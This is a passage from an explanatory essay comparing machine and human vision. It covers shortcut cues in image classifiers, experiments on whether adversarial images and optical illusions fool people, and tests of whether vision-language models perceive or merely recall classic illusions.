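| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

Removing texture from images harmed the basic network's performance much less than cutting apart local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. The older networks had a weakness that people lack, but "texture bias" seems to be the wrong name for it.

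The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the better training closed much of the gap. Modern training randomly alters the pictures in more ways, which may have encouraged the network to use a wider range of cues. Burgert and colleagues warn that some of these alterations resemble the ones in their test, which may have made the test easier. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also used ordinary labelled collections, but imitated the way an infant's vision develops. Labels alone may not favour shape, but developers can compensate by changing how they present the pictures.

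### New backgrounds and unusual poses

Changing the background tests the fourth step more directly. Xiao and colleagues cut out objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. This process itself damages the image somewhat, so they compared backgrounds from pictures of the same kind of object with backgrounds from pictures of a random kind. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with the random backgrounds.

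The best of these networks still labelled 77.6 per cent of the objects correctly on random backgrounds, compared with 85.4 per cent on matching ones. More accurate networks generally made more use of the background but also coped better when it changed. An attacker who chose the background could do far more damage, because for 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made a network give the background's label instead of the object's.

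A second test uses objects in unusual poses, since photographs seldom show a chair upside down. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rotated computer models of 51 objects and removed the background. Participants chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50 per cent. People got 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects right. The best of five networks trained mainly on pictures got 70.1 per cent, although four of the five made no mistakes on the upright objects.

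Another network had misclassified about half of the rotated pictures, which made the test harder for networks. On the other half, the best network scored 82 per cent and people still scored close to 100. Some of the five networks had learned partly from unlabelled pictures, a method called self-supervision, but this did not remove the weakness. People did much worse when they saw a picture for only a fraction of a second, so their advantage seems to depend on extra processing as well as what they have learned.

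Adding the missing poses to the training pictures is difficult. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that developers would need a very large number of such photographs to make a difference in collections of hundreds of millions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, largely overcame the problem, scoring 97.7 per cent on the rotated objects, nearly as well as people. But GPT-4 and Claude models of the time did clearly worse on rotated objects than upright ones, so adding text to the training was not enough by itself.

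### What larger and more varied training changed

Two further objections are that scale and variety remove many shortcuts, and that most current systems no longer learn from pictures and labels alone. Both are largely right. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that blurred and noisy pictures were once a good test because ImageNet contained hardly any. Collections from the web contain plenty, so a model that handles blur may have seen it in training. *LAION-C* therefore introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 people, so their ability extends beyond distortions they are likely to have seen.

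Reliance on backgrounds has been more persistent. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions, but *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that an early version recognised 88.3 per cent of waterbirds on water and only 70.1 per cent on land. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a test called CounterAnimal, which has photographs of 45 animals in usual and unusual places, such as polar bears on grass. Every CLIP model in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) was more than 5 percentage points less accurate on the photographs in unusual places. However, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that the test's creators used CLIP's own accuracy to divide the photographs, so part of the gap may come from pictures that are hard for other reasons.

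Text also introduces weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resists misleading visual cues better than simpler classifiers do, and that larger versions do better still. But writing inside a picture and words with two meanings, such as "crane", can mislead CLIP.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in models that answer questions about pictures. They collected 124 cases in which a misleading cue seemed to cause an error, such as an umbrella that led a model to call a sunny day rainy. None of the 15 models they tested scored more than 37.9 per cent on the original pictures, below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. The same models answered 64 to 85 per cent of ordinary questions correctly.

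These scores make the problem look more common than it is, because the researchers chose the cases from GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o got 11,225 of the original 55,911 questions wrong, so the 124 cases are about 1 per cent of its errors. The selection was strict, so the true share is probably higher. OpenAI's o3 model still did much worse on newly generated pictures with the same misleading cues, getting 50 per cent right compared with 85 per cent on ordinary questions.

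Models can learn to avoid such cues. Further training on generated pictures raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent on misleading cues that were not in that training. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 percentage points, presumably because the shortcuts often give the right answer.

Models from 2026 still differ from people, and from each other, in the cues they favour. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined two objects in one picture and asked which label described it best. Either answer was acceptable, so these figures show preferences, not errors:

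| Share of answers that favoured | People | Gemma 4 12B | InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left object over the right | 51% | 72% | 47% | 53% |
| The front object over the one behind | 60% | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Coarse outlines over fine detail | 80% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
| The object over a word written on it | 68% | 93% | 57% | 88% |

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a vision-language model can be told what to look for. Asking for the left object or the written word changed the answers almost completely, while asking for coarse outlines or the object in front had much less effect. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the part of the model that processes pictures passes on little usable information about several of these cues, which limits the effect of the instruction. They got much better results, between 87 and 99 per cent, by training small additions to that part.

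### What a still picture omits

A still picture with a label leaves out information that people have when they learn to see, and each omission might cause its own blind spot.

**Depth.** A photograph keeps some signs of depth, such as perspective and shading, but loses the difference between the two eyes' views. The rotated objects show that many networks are poor at recognizing things from unusual viewpoints. It is less clear that missing depth is the cause, since unusual views are also rare in training. Newer models have a milder form of the problem. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asked models to judge from pictures how much of a task was complete. When the camera angle changed, GPT-5's error score rose from 14.6 to 20.5, though a second measure of its performance stayed the same.

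If the argument is right, a system that has never seen anything move will misread pictures of actions, and one that has never touched anything will confuse materials. Yang, Lee and colleagues' collection contains possible examples. One model wrongly described a person as kicking somebody because their legs were close together, and another mistook a scarf for a stuffed toy. People can answer these questions from the same still pictures, perhaps because of what they know about bodies and cloth. But such mistakes could have many other causes. A fair test would compare two similar systems, only one of which had learned from video or touch.

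Training on images and labels leaves out the results of acting. A child who lifts a goldfish out of its bowl discovers that the fish and the water are separate things. In effect, the child creates one of the missing rows of the goldfish table, a goldfish without water. A system that only receives pictures gets that example only if somebody photographs it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* makes a similar point about language models, that observations alone are not enough to distinguish what usually goes with a result from what would happen if somebody intervened. This is a sound reason to expect blind spots, but it does not show that a system must act for itself, because its developers can intervene on its behalf.

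Training on images and labels leaves out the reason for each label. This omission has the clearest evidence, including the X-ray classifier that used a metal token. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) suggests supplying the reason by marking the relevant cue in each training picture. Another remedy is to make the wrong cue useless. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy rose by 17.3 percentage points on such pictures but fell on the original photographs, where the background helps to identify the object.

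## Whether people make the machines' mistakes

People misjudge some pictures as reliably as networks do, and both kinds of error may have the same explanation. *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that everyday experience trains the visual system much as labelled pictures train a classifier. The brain uses assumptions about the world to reduce the signals from the eyes to a summary of objects and their positions. An illusion is a picture for which one of these assumptions is false. The essay calls this the archetypal out-of-distribution error, and suggests looking at illusions to learn how such errors feel from the inside.

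### Objections and replies

A commenter on the essay raised three difficulties. Attackers can push a classifier towards almost any label, but illusions cause only a few kinds of easily described errors, such as a line that looks too long. Illusions are also easy to notice, while many adversarial changes are not. Finally, each defence against adversarial examples seems to reveal another class that is slightly harder to stop, whereas the list of illusions seems short and stable.

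The essayist replied that pictures aimed at a particular wrong answer could exist for people too, but that most would work on only a few brains, just as changing a single pixel usually fools only one network. People can also move around a picture, and many adversarial changes stop working when the picture is rotated or resized. The essayist answered the second objection by saying that people know only about the illusions they have noticed. The third did not trouble the essayist, because categories have fuzzy edges and there will always be more borderline cases.

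The second reply is good, since an illusion that nobody had noticed would not be on anyone's list. The first is harder to accept. Changes computed for one network often fool others, so changes computed for one brain might also fool other brains. Nobody can compute such changes for a brain, but researchers have shown people pictures designed to fool networks. Those experiments are discussed below, after a check on whether illusions really do come from unfamiliar input.

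### Rules that usually work

The LessWrong discussion includes a well-known picture of a cylinder standing on a chequered board. Two squares are the same grey, but the one in the cylinder's shadow looks lighter. According to the essayist, an illusion is strong when the rule behind it has often proved true and useful, and nearly everyone has seen shadows.

This explanation is sensible, but it fits badly with the essay's title. A glitch token is out of distribution because it hardly ever appears in the model's training data, whereas the chequered board is a familiar kind of scene, which people judge by a rule they have used all their lives. On a real board the rule would give the right answer, because the square in shadow really would be paler, and the answer is wrong only if the question is about the ink on the page.

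The Müller-Lyer illusion may work in a similar way. A line with fins that spread outwards from its ends looks longer than an equal line with fins that fold back like arrowheads. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes a study by Howe and Purves, who photographed hills, grass and trees and used a laser scanner to measure the distance to every point. They searched the pictures for places that matched the two figures. Where the fins spread outwards, the physical object that produced the line was more likely to be long.

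Suppose, using invented figures, that a line of a certain length in the eye's image comes from an object that is on average 110 centimetres long if its fins spread outwards and 90 centimetres long if they fold back. A visual system that uses these averages will judge lengths in outdoor scenes better than one that ignores the fins. It will also judge two equal lines on paper to be unequal if their fins differ, because the drawing looks like an ordinary image but was produced in an unusual way.

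Illusions of this kind are more like shortcuts, such as detecting cows by the grass around them, than glitch tokens. But the rule about shadows rarely fails in ordinary life, unlike the grass rule, which often does.

Some illusions fit the essay's argument better, such as the autostereograms it mentions, which are flat printed patterns that appear to have depth when viewed in the right way. Few people see them in everyday life. Yet nearly everyone's visual system interprets them in the same definite way, which suggests that established rules still constrain it.

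### The first hours of sight

If experience trains people to see illusions, someone with no visual experience should not see them. This is hard to test because, as Scientific American's *Illusions in the Formerly Blind* explains, newborn babies cannot describe what they see, and anyone old enough to do so has usually been seeing for years. The exceptions are people who were born blind and gained sight later.

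Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues (2015), in *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset*, tested children aged 8 to 16 in this position. They used the Müller-Lyer figure and the Ponzo figure, in which two equal bars lie across converging lines and the bar nearer the narrow end looks longer. The children were susceptible to both. Amir and Firestone give the details of the Müller-Lyer test. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye in nine children in north India who had dense cataracts in both eyes. The children wore a patch for 48 hours and took the test shortly after it came off. All nine chose the line with the outspread fins as longer in every version of the figure.

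Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who favour a cultural explanation of the illusion, objected that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and nobody knew how much the children had seen when very young. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children guessing at random would all pick the predicted line only once in 512 attempts. The parents had noticed the blindness within months of birth, and although some of the children could probably tell light from dark, that would not have taught them about corners or perspective. They accept that the measure was crude, but it only had to show whether the illusion was present.

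The result is a problem for the idea that illusions come from unfamiliar input. Almost everything these children saw was unfamiliar. If that had left their responses unconstrained, they should have disagreed with each other. But they all made the same error as people who have always been able to see, so something in the visual system must already bias them towards it.

Amir and Firestone think it at least as plausible that evolution built the regularities of natural scenes into the visual system as that each person learns them. They also describe an experiment in which guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the fish then saw the Müller-Lyer figure, they preferred the line that looks longer to people. The essay's comparison could hold if "training" included evolution, but the illusion would still come from a well-established rule.

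People, including those born blind, also experience the illusion by touch. In one experiment with raised lines, blindfolded people judged the two lines equal when one was 1.3 times as long as the other, compared with 1.28 times in the visual version. An explanation based only on how scenes look is therefore probably incomplete.

Experience may still change the strength of the illusion. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* (2023) found it stronger in children with impaired sight from birth than in children with healthy sight, and weaker in older children. If seeing many carpentered corners created the illusion, it should grow with age. In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (2023), two children tested four to six days after surgery on both eyes were more susceptible to illusions of length than of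 size. Some illusions may therefore not be present from the start, though two children are too few to settle the matter.

### Do people in different cultures see different illusions?

The strongest evidence that illusions depend on a person's surroundings came from the 1960s, when a team led by Marshall Segall showed the Müller-Lyer figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. American students saw a strong illusion, while some groups, such as the San of southern Africa, hardly saw one. The researchers suggested that people who grow up among rectangular rooms and buildings learn to read the fins as corners. If so, this would be a close human parallel to a network that learns from a narrow collection of pictures.

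Amir and Firestone argue that this account is almost certainly false. Besides the evidence from children, fish and touch, they cite earlier research that found different patterns. In 1905, W. H. R. Rivers reported a stronger illusion among forest-dwelling groups in India than among English participants. A later study in South Africa found it stronger among rural Xhosa people than urban ones.

They also found problems in the 1960s data. South African mine workers, who spent their days in a built environment, were among the groups with the weakest illusion. The researchers relied on interpreters to translate the instructions and weren't always sure what participants had been told. They also discarded people whose answers seemed confused, in some cases more than half of a group. One reason for exclusion was always choosing the line with the outspread fins, which somebody with a very strong illusion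 might also do.

This is a strong case against the claim that buildings create the illusion, but a weaker one against the claim that surroundings affect its strength, because unreliable data cannot show that the groups were the same.

*Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, a newer paper, reports a much larger difference in responses to the Coffer illusion, a picture in which people can see either rectangles or circles. Among participants from the United States and Britain, 97 per cent saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia, 96 per cent saw only circles or saw them first. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* cautions that researchers would need more evidence before attributing the difference to the shapes of the groups' buildings.

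Both groups are right about the Coffer picture, because it contains both shapes. Like the dress, it can be seen in two ways, and experience may well influence which one a person sees. The Müller-Lyer figure has only one right answer, which a ruler can confirm, and the evidence that experience produces the error is much weaker.

### Adversarial pictures seen for a moment

Researchers can test more directly whether people share the machines' weaknesses by showing them adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed their pictures to be as likely as possible to fool people. They computed changes that fooled ten networks at once, because such changes are more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the human eye does. Each pixel could change by 32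 brightness levels out of 255, so the changes were visible, but people with enough time could still tell what the pictures showed.

The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Some pictures were unaltered, and others had been changed in a way meant to make a cat be mistaken for a dog or a dog for a cat.

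Any visible change might make a picture harder to recognize, so the researchers also made a control image by turning the computed change upside down before adding it. This kept the amount of disturbance the same but almost completely removed its effect on networks. People still made more errors with the correctly placed change than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper, appears to include the same experiment and reports an increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points.

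In another condition, neither answer was right. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of animals and vegetables, people chose the answer the attack favoured more than half the time. This result is the more important one because ordinary damage to a picture would not favour one wrong answer over another.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their pictures fooled people in a hurry but generally not people with unlimited time. They suggested that the brain's feedback connections, which the networks lacked, might protect people who can look for longer. But when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5 per cent of the attacked pictures and 8.9 per cent of the controls. They acknowledged that the correctly placed changes might have covered up useful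 parts of the picture. That could also explain some of the original effect, but it could not easily explain the choice between two wrong answers.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019) did the opposite in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, using pictures made without regard to human vision. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess those answers. In the first of eight experiments, people saw 48 of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had made for AlexNet. They picked the machine's label over a random label from another image 74 per cent of the time.

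The other experiments used altered digits, static, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading surfaces. For most of these, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who did better than chance, which was usually between 80 and 90 per cent. They took this as evidence that people and networks use similar features.

In 2020, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that a person can beat chance while disagreeing with the machine nearly every time. With 48 labels to choose from, somebody who matched the machine on only two of the 48 images counted as above chance. By the same method, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine. They recalculated the results as average agreement:

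| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image, two labels | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling image, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling image, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit, nine digits to choose from | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with an altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
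| Altered object, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

People clearly did better than guessing, but for many of the pictures they did not give the machine's answer. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including a recognizable picture of a chain-link fence.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. For example, a network labelled an image containing a bright orange curve "volcano" with more than 99 per cent confidence. If the alternatives are random, "volcano" may be the only label that suggests anything orange, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Across ten images with alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent with random alternatives and 25 per cent expected from guessing.

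The researchers used their own judgement to choose difficult competing labels, so this experiment does not measure typical agreement. It is still a fair test of whether people recognise a volcano. People would not mistake a photograph of a real volcano for a table lamp, and the networks chose from all 1,000 labels.

Using different pictures also reduced agreement between people and the network. When people saw the least convincing of several fooling images for the same label, they chose the network's label less often than chance, although the network was equally confident about all of the images. With newly made static, they did no better than chance overall, or on any single image. Even with images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks, people choosing between competing labels picked the machine's answer slightly less often than chance.

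Zhou and Firestone suggested that people might miss some adversarial patterns because their eyes are not sharp enough, in which case we would learn little from these misses about how people recognise objects. That may be true of the faintest changes. But Dujmović and colleagues note that the same method produced both readable and unreadable images, and that networks also fail after changes that anyone can see, such as turning an object to an unusual angle.

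Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, which may be their most useful suggestion. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An ordinary classifier cannot express this difference because it must choose a label. The distinction helps explain some fooling images, such as the pattern of red stitching that a network labeled a baseball. It does not explain the static, in which people usually see no resemblance. The forced choice is also only part of the problem, since the digit-reading network that could reject all ten digits still accepted one for most images of static.

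### Changes too small to notice

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could make sense of the faint changes across a whole picture that first drew attention to adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues, mostly at Google or Google DeepMind, tested such changes with a more sensitive method. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, let them look for as long as they liked, and asked a question such as "Which is more cat-like?"

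The photograph might show an omelette, with two versions altered so that networks classified one as a cat and the other as a truck. The visible content was the same in both, so it could not help people choose. According to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), people typically felt that their choice was arbitrary.

The researchers ran three main versions of the experiment, each with about 390 people, because each version had a different weakness:

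- In the first, both pictures showed a cat, and one change made it more cat-like to networks while the other made it less so. People may simply have preferred the sharper picture.
- In the second, one picture contained a change towards a wrong label and the other contained the same change flipped from left to right. People may have noticed that one looked more distorted, although a further test suggested that they were not choosing on that basis.
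- In the third, the two changes aimed at different wrong labels, as with the omelette, and the researchers asked about each label in turn. The question was odd, but a general preference for one picture could not explain why the answers changed with it.

People tended to choose the same picture as the networks in all three versions, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. Larger changes had more effect. This is good evidence that people can pick up some of the same faint patterns as networks, though the effect is very small. In the third version, which had the smallest changes, people chose the picture that the attack was designed to favour on 52 per cent of trials, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network that had not been used to make the pictures.

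A simple calculation shows how far apart these figures are. Suppose that a viewer responds to the hidden pattern on a share s of the trials and guesses on the rest. Then

share of choices that follow the attack = s + (1 − s) / 2

The people's 52 per cent gives an s of 0.04, or one trial in 25, while the network's 85.3 per cent gives about 0.71, roughly 18 times as much. The people still saw an omelette, so they did not make the network's mistake. They showed only a slight tendency to find one omelette more cat-like than another.

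The experiment also partly answers the first objection raised on LessWrong. Attackers can choose a label and shift people's judgements towards it, as they can with a classifier. But they have not made people see a different object when they have plenty of time to look.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People learn from richer experience than still photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming things, and perceive objects in three dimensions. Their brains also have many feedback connections. Other researchers have found that larger training collections, training on several tasks at once and feedback connections can each make networks more robust, but nobody has shown how much of the difference between networks and people each explains.

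When choosing between pictures made to fool two types of network, people also preferred those made with a self-attention network, which can directly relate distant parts of a picture, to those made with a convolutional network. The self-attention network's changes contained more edges, so some of what people and networks share may be sensitivity to faint outlines. However, the strength of the edges was only weakly related to people's choices.

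### Mistakes, discoveries and artefacts

If people respond slightly to the patterns that fool networks, those patterns may not be meaningless. Ilyas and colleagues had already shown that some of them help to predict the right label for new pictures. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that a useful pattern could still be either a real feature of the world that people cannot perceive or an artefact that the method of processing adds.

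Lens flare is Buckner's simplest example. The bright spots in a photograph taken towards the sun can reveal where the light was and how strong it was. But they depend on the lens as much as on the sun, and anyone who took them for objects in the scene would be wrong.

A second example comes from Buckner's own experience. During a stay in Germany, Buckner used to cycle through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees would bring on a visual migraine, with a jagged pattern spreading across the field of view. Buckner had these migraines nowhere else during that stay, so the pattern was a perfect sign of being in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

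A network could produce something similar if the way it combines pixels reacts to a regularity in the pictures. The resulting internal signal might help to predict "cat" without corresponding to any part of a cat. An attacker who triggered that signal would cause a wrong answer, even though the network had learned more than random noise from its training pictures. Buckner presents this as a possibility that researchers need to investigate.

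Buckner also thinks that a pattern is not necessarily an artefact just because people cannot see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in feathers that look plain to most people. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what the viewer wants. The director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose, to suggest a bright future.

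Buckner proposes two ways to tell the difference. Researchers can analyse the same data with very different methods and see whether the pattern keeps appearing. They can also try to use the pattern to change something. Preventing the migraine would not alter the forest, but if changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folded, the pattern would probably be real.

The first test is hard to apply to image classifiers, because many networks share similar designs and training pictures and so could share the same artefacts. People are a more independent check. The small effect that Veerabadran and colleagues found suggests that at least some of the patterns are in the pictures and do not come only from how networks process them. Nakkiran's changes taught a new network almost nothing about real pictures, so they seem to be plain errors rather than useful artefacts.

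### An unknown symbol and an unknown token

None of these experiments has a direct equivalent for glitch tokens. The nearest human situation is probably seeing a written symbol for the first time. Someone who reads only English and sees an unfamiliar Chinese character can say that they don't know it, describe it, and usually make a rough copy. They don't respond with an insult or an unrelated word.

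The comparison is not quite fair, because a person can copy a written character one part at a time, and its lines, curves and dots are all familiar. A language model receives a glitch token whole, so it has no smaller parts to copy.

The newly sighted children are closer to the model's position because they lacked years of practice at interpreting what they saw. Amir and Firestone mention that patients in the same project had trouble separating the objects in a scene and matching shapes they saw to shapes they touched. But the children still gave sensible, consistent answers about the lengths of lines, so their visual systems must have been able to organise unfamiliar input to some extent.

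GlitchPatch in effect gives a language model the strokes, by splitting the string into shorter tokens that it knows.

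## Whether machines see human illusions

The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and know they are equal. When these people report a difference, they are describing what they see. A vision-language model that says the top line looks longer may likewise have represented that line as longer when it processed the picture. But its training material contains the famous illusions and explanations of them, so it may instead have recognised the figure and repeated what people say about it.

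An answer that the lines are equal is just as hard to interpret, since textbooks say that too. Early results also conflicted. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) found that four vision-language models mostly did not share people's illusions. Mao et al. (2025), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, found human-like biases in every model they studied. They generated 19,000 realistic pictures of colour illusions so that the models could not simply remember a famous drawing, though the models could still have learned general rules about how colours look.

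### Illusions in pictures that contain none

Researchers can test whether a model is examining a famous illusion or recalling the usual answer by changing the figure so that the usual answer is wrong. Tomer Ullman did this in 2024 with what he called "illusion-illusions", pictures that resemble well-known illusions but do not deceive anyone. Vision-language models still reported illusions in them. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025), Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues point out that Ullman tested no human participants and was the only judge of what the models' free-form answers meant. They ran a similar test with fixed answer options and 52 people.

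One of their figures was the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two red circles are the same size but the one surrounded by small black circles looks bigger. In the fake version, the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. For each picture, the researchers asked which circle is bigger and which appears bigger. The table shows how often both answers matched the most common human answer to each question. For the models, the last two rows include only figures whose genuine version the model answered correctly.

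| Pictures | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 62.5% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| Fake illusions | 100% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Fake illusions without the surrounding shapes | 100% | 52.4% | 11.8% |

GPT-4o seemed to understand the genuine illusions better than people, who were sometimes fooled about the real sizes or colours. On the fake ones, it usually answered that one circle looked bigger but that the two were really equal, which is the textbook explanation of the genuine illusion but wrong for the fake. Recall of known illusions explains Claude's mistakes less well, because Claude did almost as badly when the researchers removed the surrounding shapes and left no illusion to recognise. It may have tended to call similar shapes equal.

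Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They too altered the figures to create a real difference, and made control images of both versions by removing the parts that cause the illusion. They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", and counted a model as right only if it got both right. These are the results for four of the models:

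| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.1 per cent across the two kinds of illusion picture, but they behaved quite differently. GPT-5 almost always gave the answer that was right for the famous figure, even when people could easily see that the picture differed from it.

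The researchers divided the fall in accuracy on the illusions by the fall on the controls to measure how much the illusion itself contributed. The ratio is 1.97 for GPT-5 (87.3 / 44.3), which they interpret as memory overriding the picture. It is 0.13 for the small Qwen model, because that model could hardly detect the differences even without an illusion. It is 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1, which they call a competition between perception and memory. The ratio is not enough to show such a competition, since a value near 1 means only that accuracy fell about equally with and without the illusion.

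When the researchers told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, it detected many of the differences it had missed, and its accuracy on altered illusions of size rose by 64 percentage points. But its accuracy on the original figures fell by 84 points because it now reported differences that did not exist. A system that saw the illusion would produce both results, and so would one that had merely switched from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different".

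### Twenty-five illusions and eight kinds of question

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried to separate these possibilities in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Watanabe tested each model with "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) switched off and on, using 300 new drawings of 25 classical illusions in varied colours, sizes and positions. Each illusion had four drawings of a normal version, four of a control version without the parts that cause the illusion, and four of a version with those parts reversed. Reversing the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, makes the other line look longer.

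Watanabe asked about every image in eight ways. For a Müller-Lyer figure whose top line looks longer, they were:

1. Give a false fact, that the bottom line is slightly longer, and ask which line looks longer even so.
2. Ask which line looks longer, without any comment.
3. Warn the model not to be fooled by appearances.
4. Ask which line is actually longer.
5. Tell the model that the figure is an illusion.
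6. Tell it that this is an illusion of length.
7. Tell it the illusion's name.
8. Tell it that the lines are equal, and ask which looks longer even so.

The fourth question is about the physical fact, and all the others are about how the picture looks. With three wordings of each question and 16 repetitions, there were 115,200 answers in each of the four settings, or 460,800 in total.

A simple count of illusion answers could mislead, because a model may just prefer the word "top". For the 13 illusions where the answer names a side, Watanabe therefore calculated a direction measure from the normal and reversed images together:

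D = answers naming the illusion's side / all answers naming a side

Suppose the illusion favours "top" in 100 normal images and "bottom" in 100 reversed ones. A model biased towards "top" might answer "top" 70 times, "bottom" 10 times and "same" 20 times on each set. On the normal images alone, it seems to see the illusion. But over both sets, it picks the illusion's side 80 times and the other side 80 times, so D is 0.5. A model that responds to the fins might give the same answers on the normal images but swap "top" and "bottom" on the reversed ones. It then picks the illusion's side in 140 of its 160 "top" or "bottom" answers, so D is 0.875.

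The other 12 illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a triangle. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images.

Illusion answers became rare when the question was about the physical fact. They made up 13 per cent of Haiku's answers without thinking, 3 per cent with thinking, and less than 1 per cent of Sonnet's in either setting. They were common when the question was about appearance, even after the models had been told the truth. Haiku then gave the illusion answer 71 per cent of the time without thinking and 81 per cent with it, while Sonnet gave it 89 per cent of the time without thinking and 87 per cent with it. Only the warning reduced illusion answers to questions about appearance.

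The words "even so" may have encouraged the models to name a side, so D is the better measure. After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking had an average D of 0.85 and Haiku with thinking 0.77. Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, so its answers hardly depended on the parts that cause the illusions. For Sonnet with thinking, 16 of the 25 illusions had an effect that depended on those parts, compared with six for Haiku without thinking.

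Every time Sonnet named a side of the Müller-Lyer figure, its answer followed the fins, but the Ponzo figure had no consistent effect. Sonnet may not differ from people in this. Watanabe did not test any people, and Shinozaki and colleagues had to discard their own Ponzo picture because only 28.9 per cent of their participants saw its lines as unequal.

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer to the control images as well:

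- the Fraser spiral, a set of circles that looks like a spiral
- the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs suggest a triangle that nobody has drawn
- the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, which seem to move
- the Ouchi pattern, which seems to shimmer
- the rotating snakes, discs that seem to turn (for Haiku only)

In the first four, the models gave the illusion answer to at least 90 per cent of the controls in every setting. Sonnet reported a Kanizsa triangle more often in the controls, where the notches faced outwards, than in the real illusion. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and its usual answer before the models replied. Recall of the usual answers explains these cases well.

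Sonnet and Haiku both described the controls for the rotating snakes illusion as turning, though people see no movement in them. But when Sonnet with thinking gave a direction for the real illusion, it was nearly always the one people would see, which depends on the order of light and dark areas. Haiku gave the same direction whatever the order.

### What these answers cannot settle

A high D shows that the answer depends on the picture, but not that the model misjudges the lengths of the lines. A model could score a perfect 1 by detecting which way the fins point and using the learned fact that lines with outspread fins look longer to people. Watanabe accepts that the data cannot rule out that the models learned how people describe such figures.

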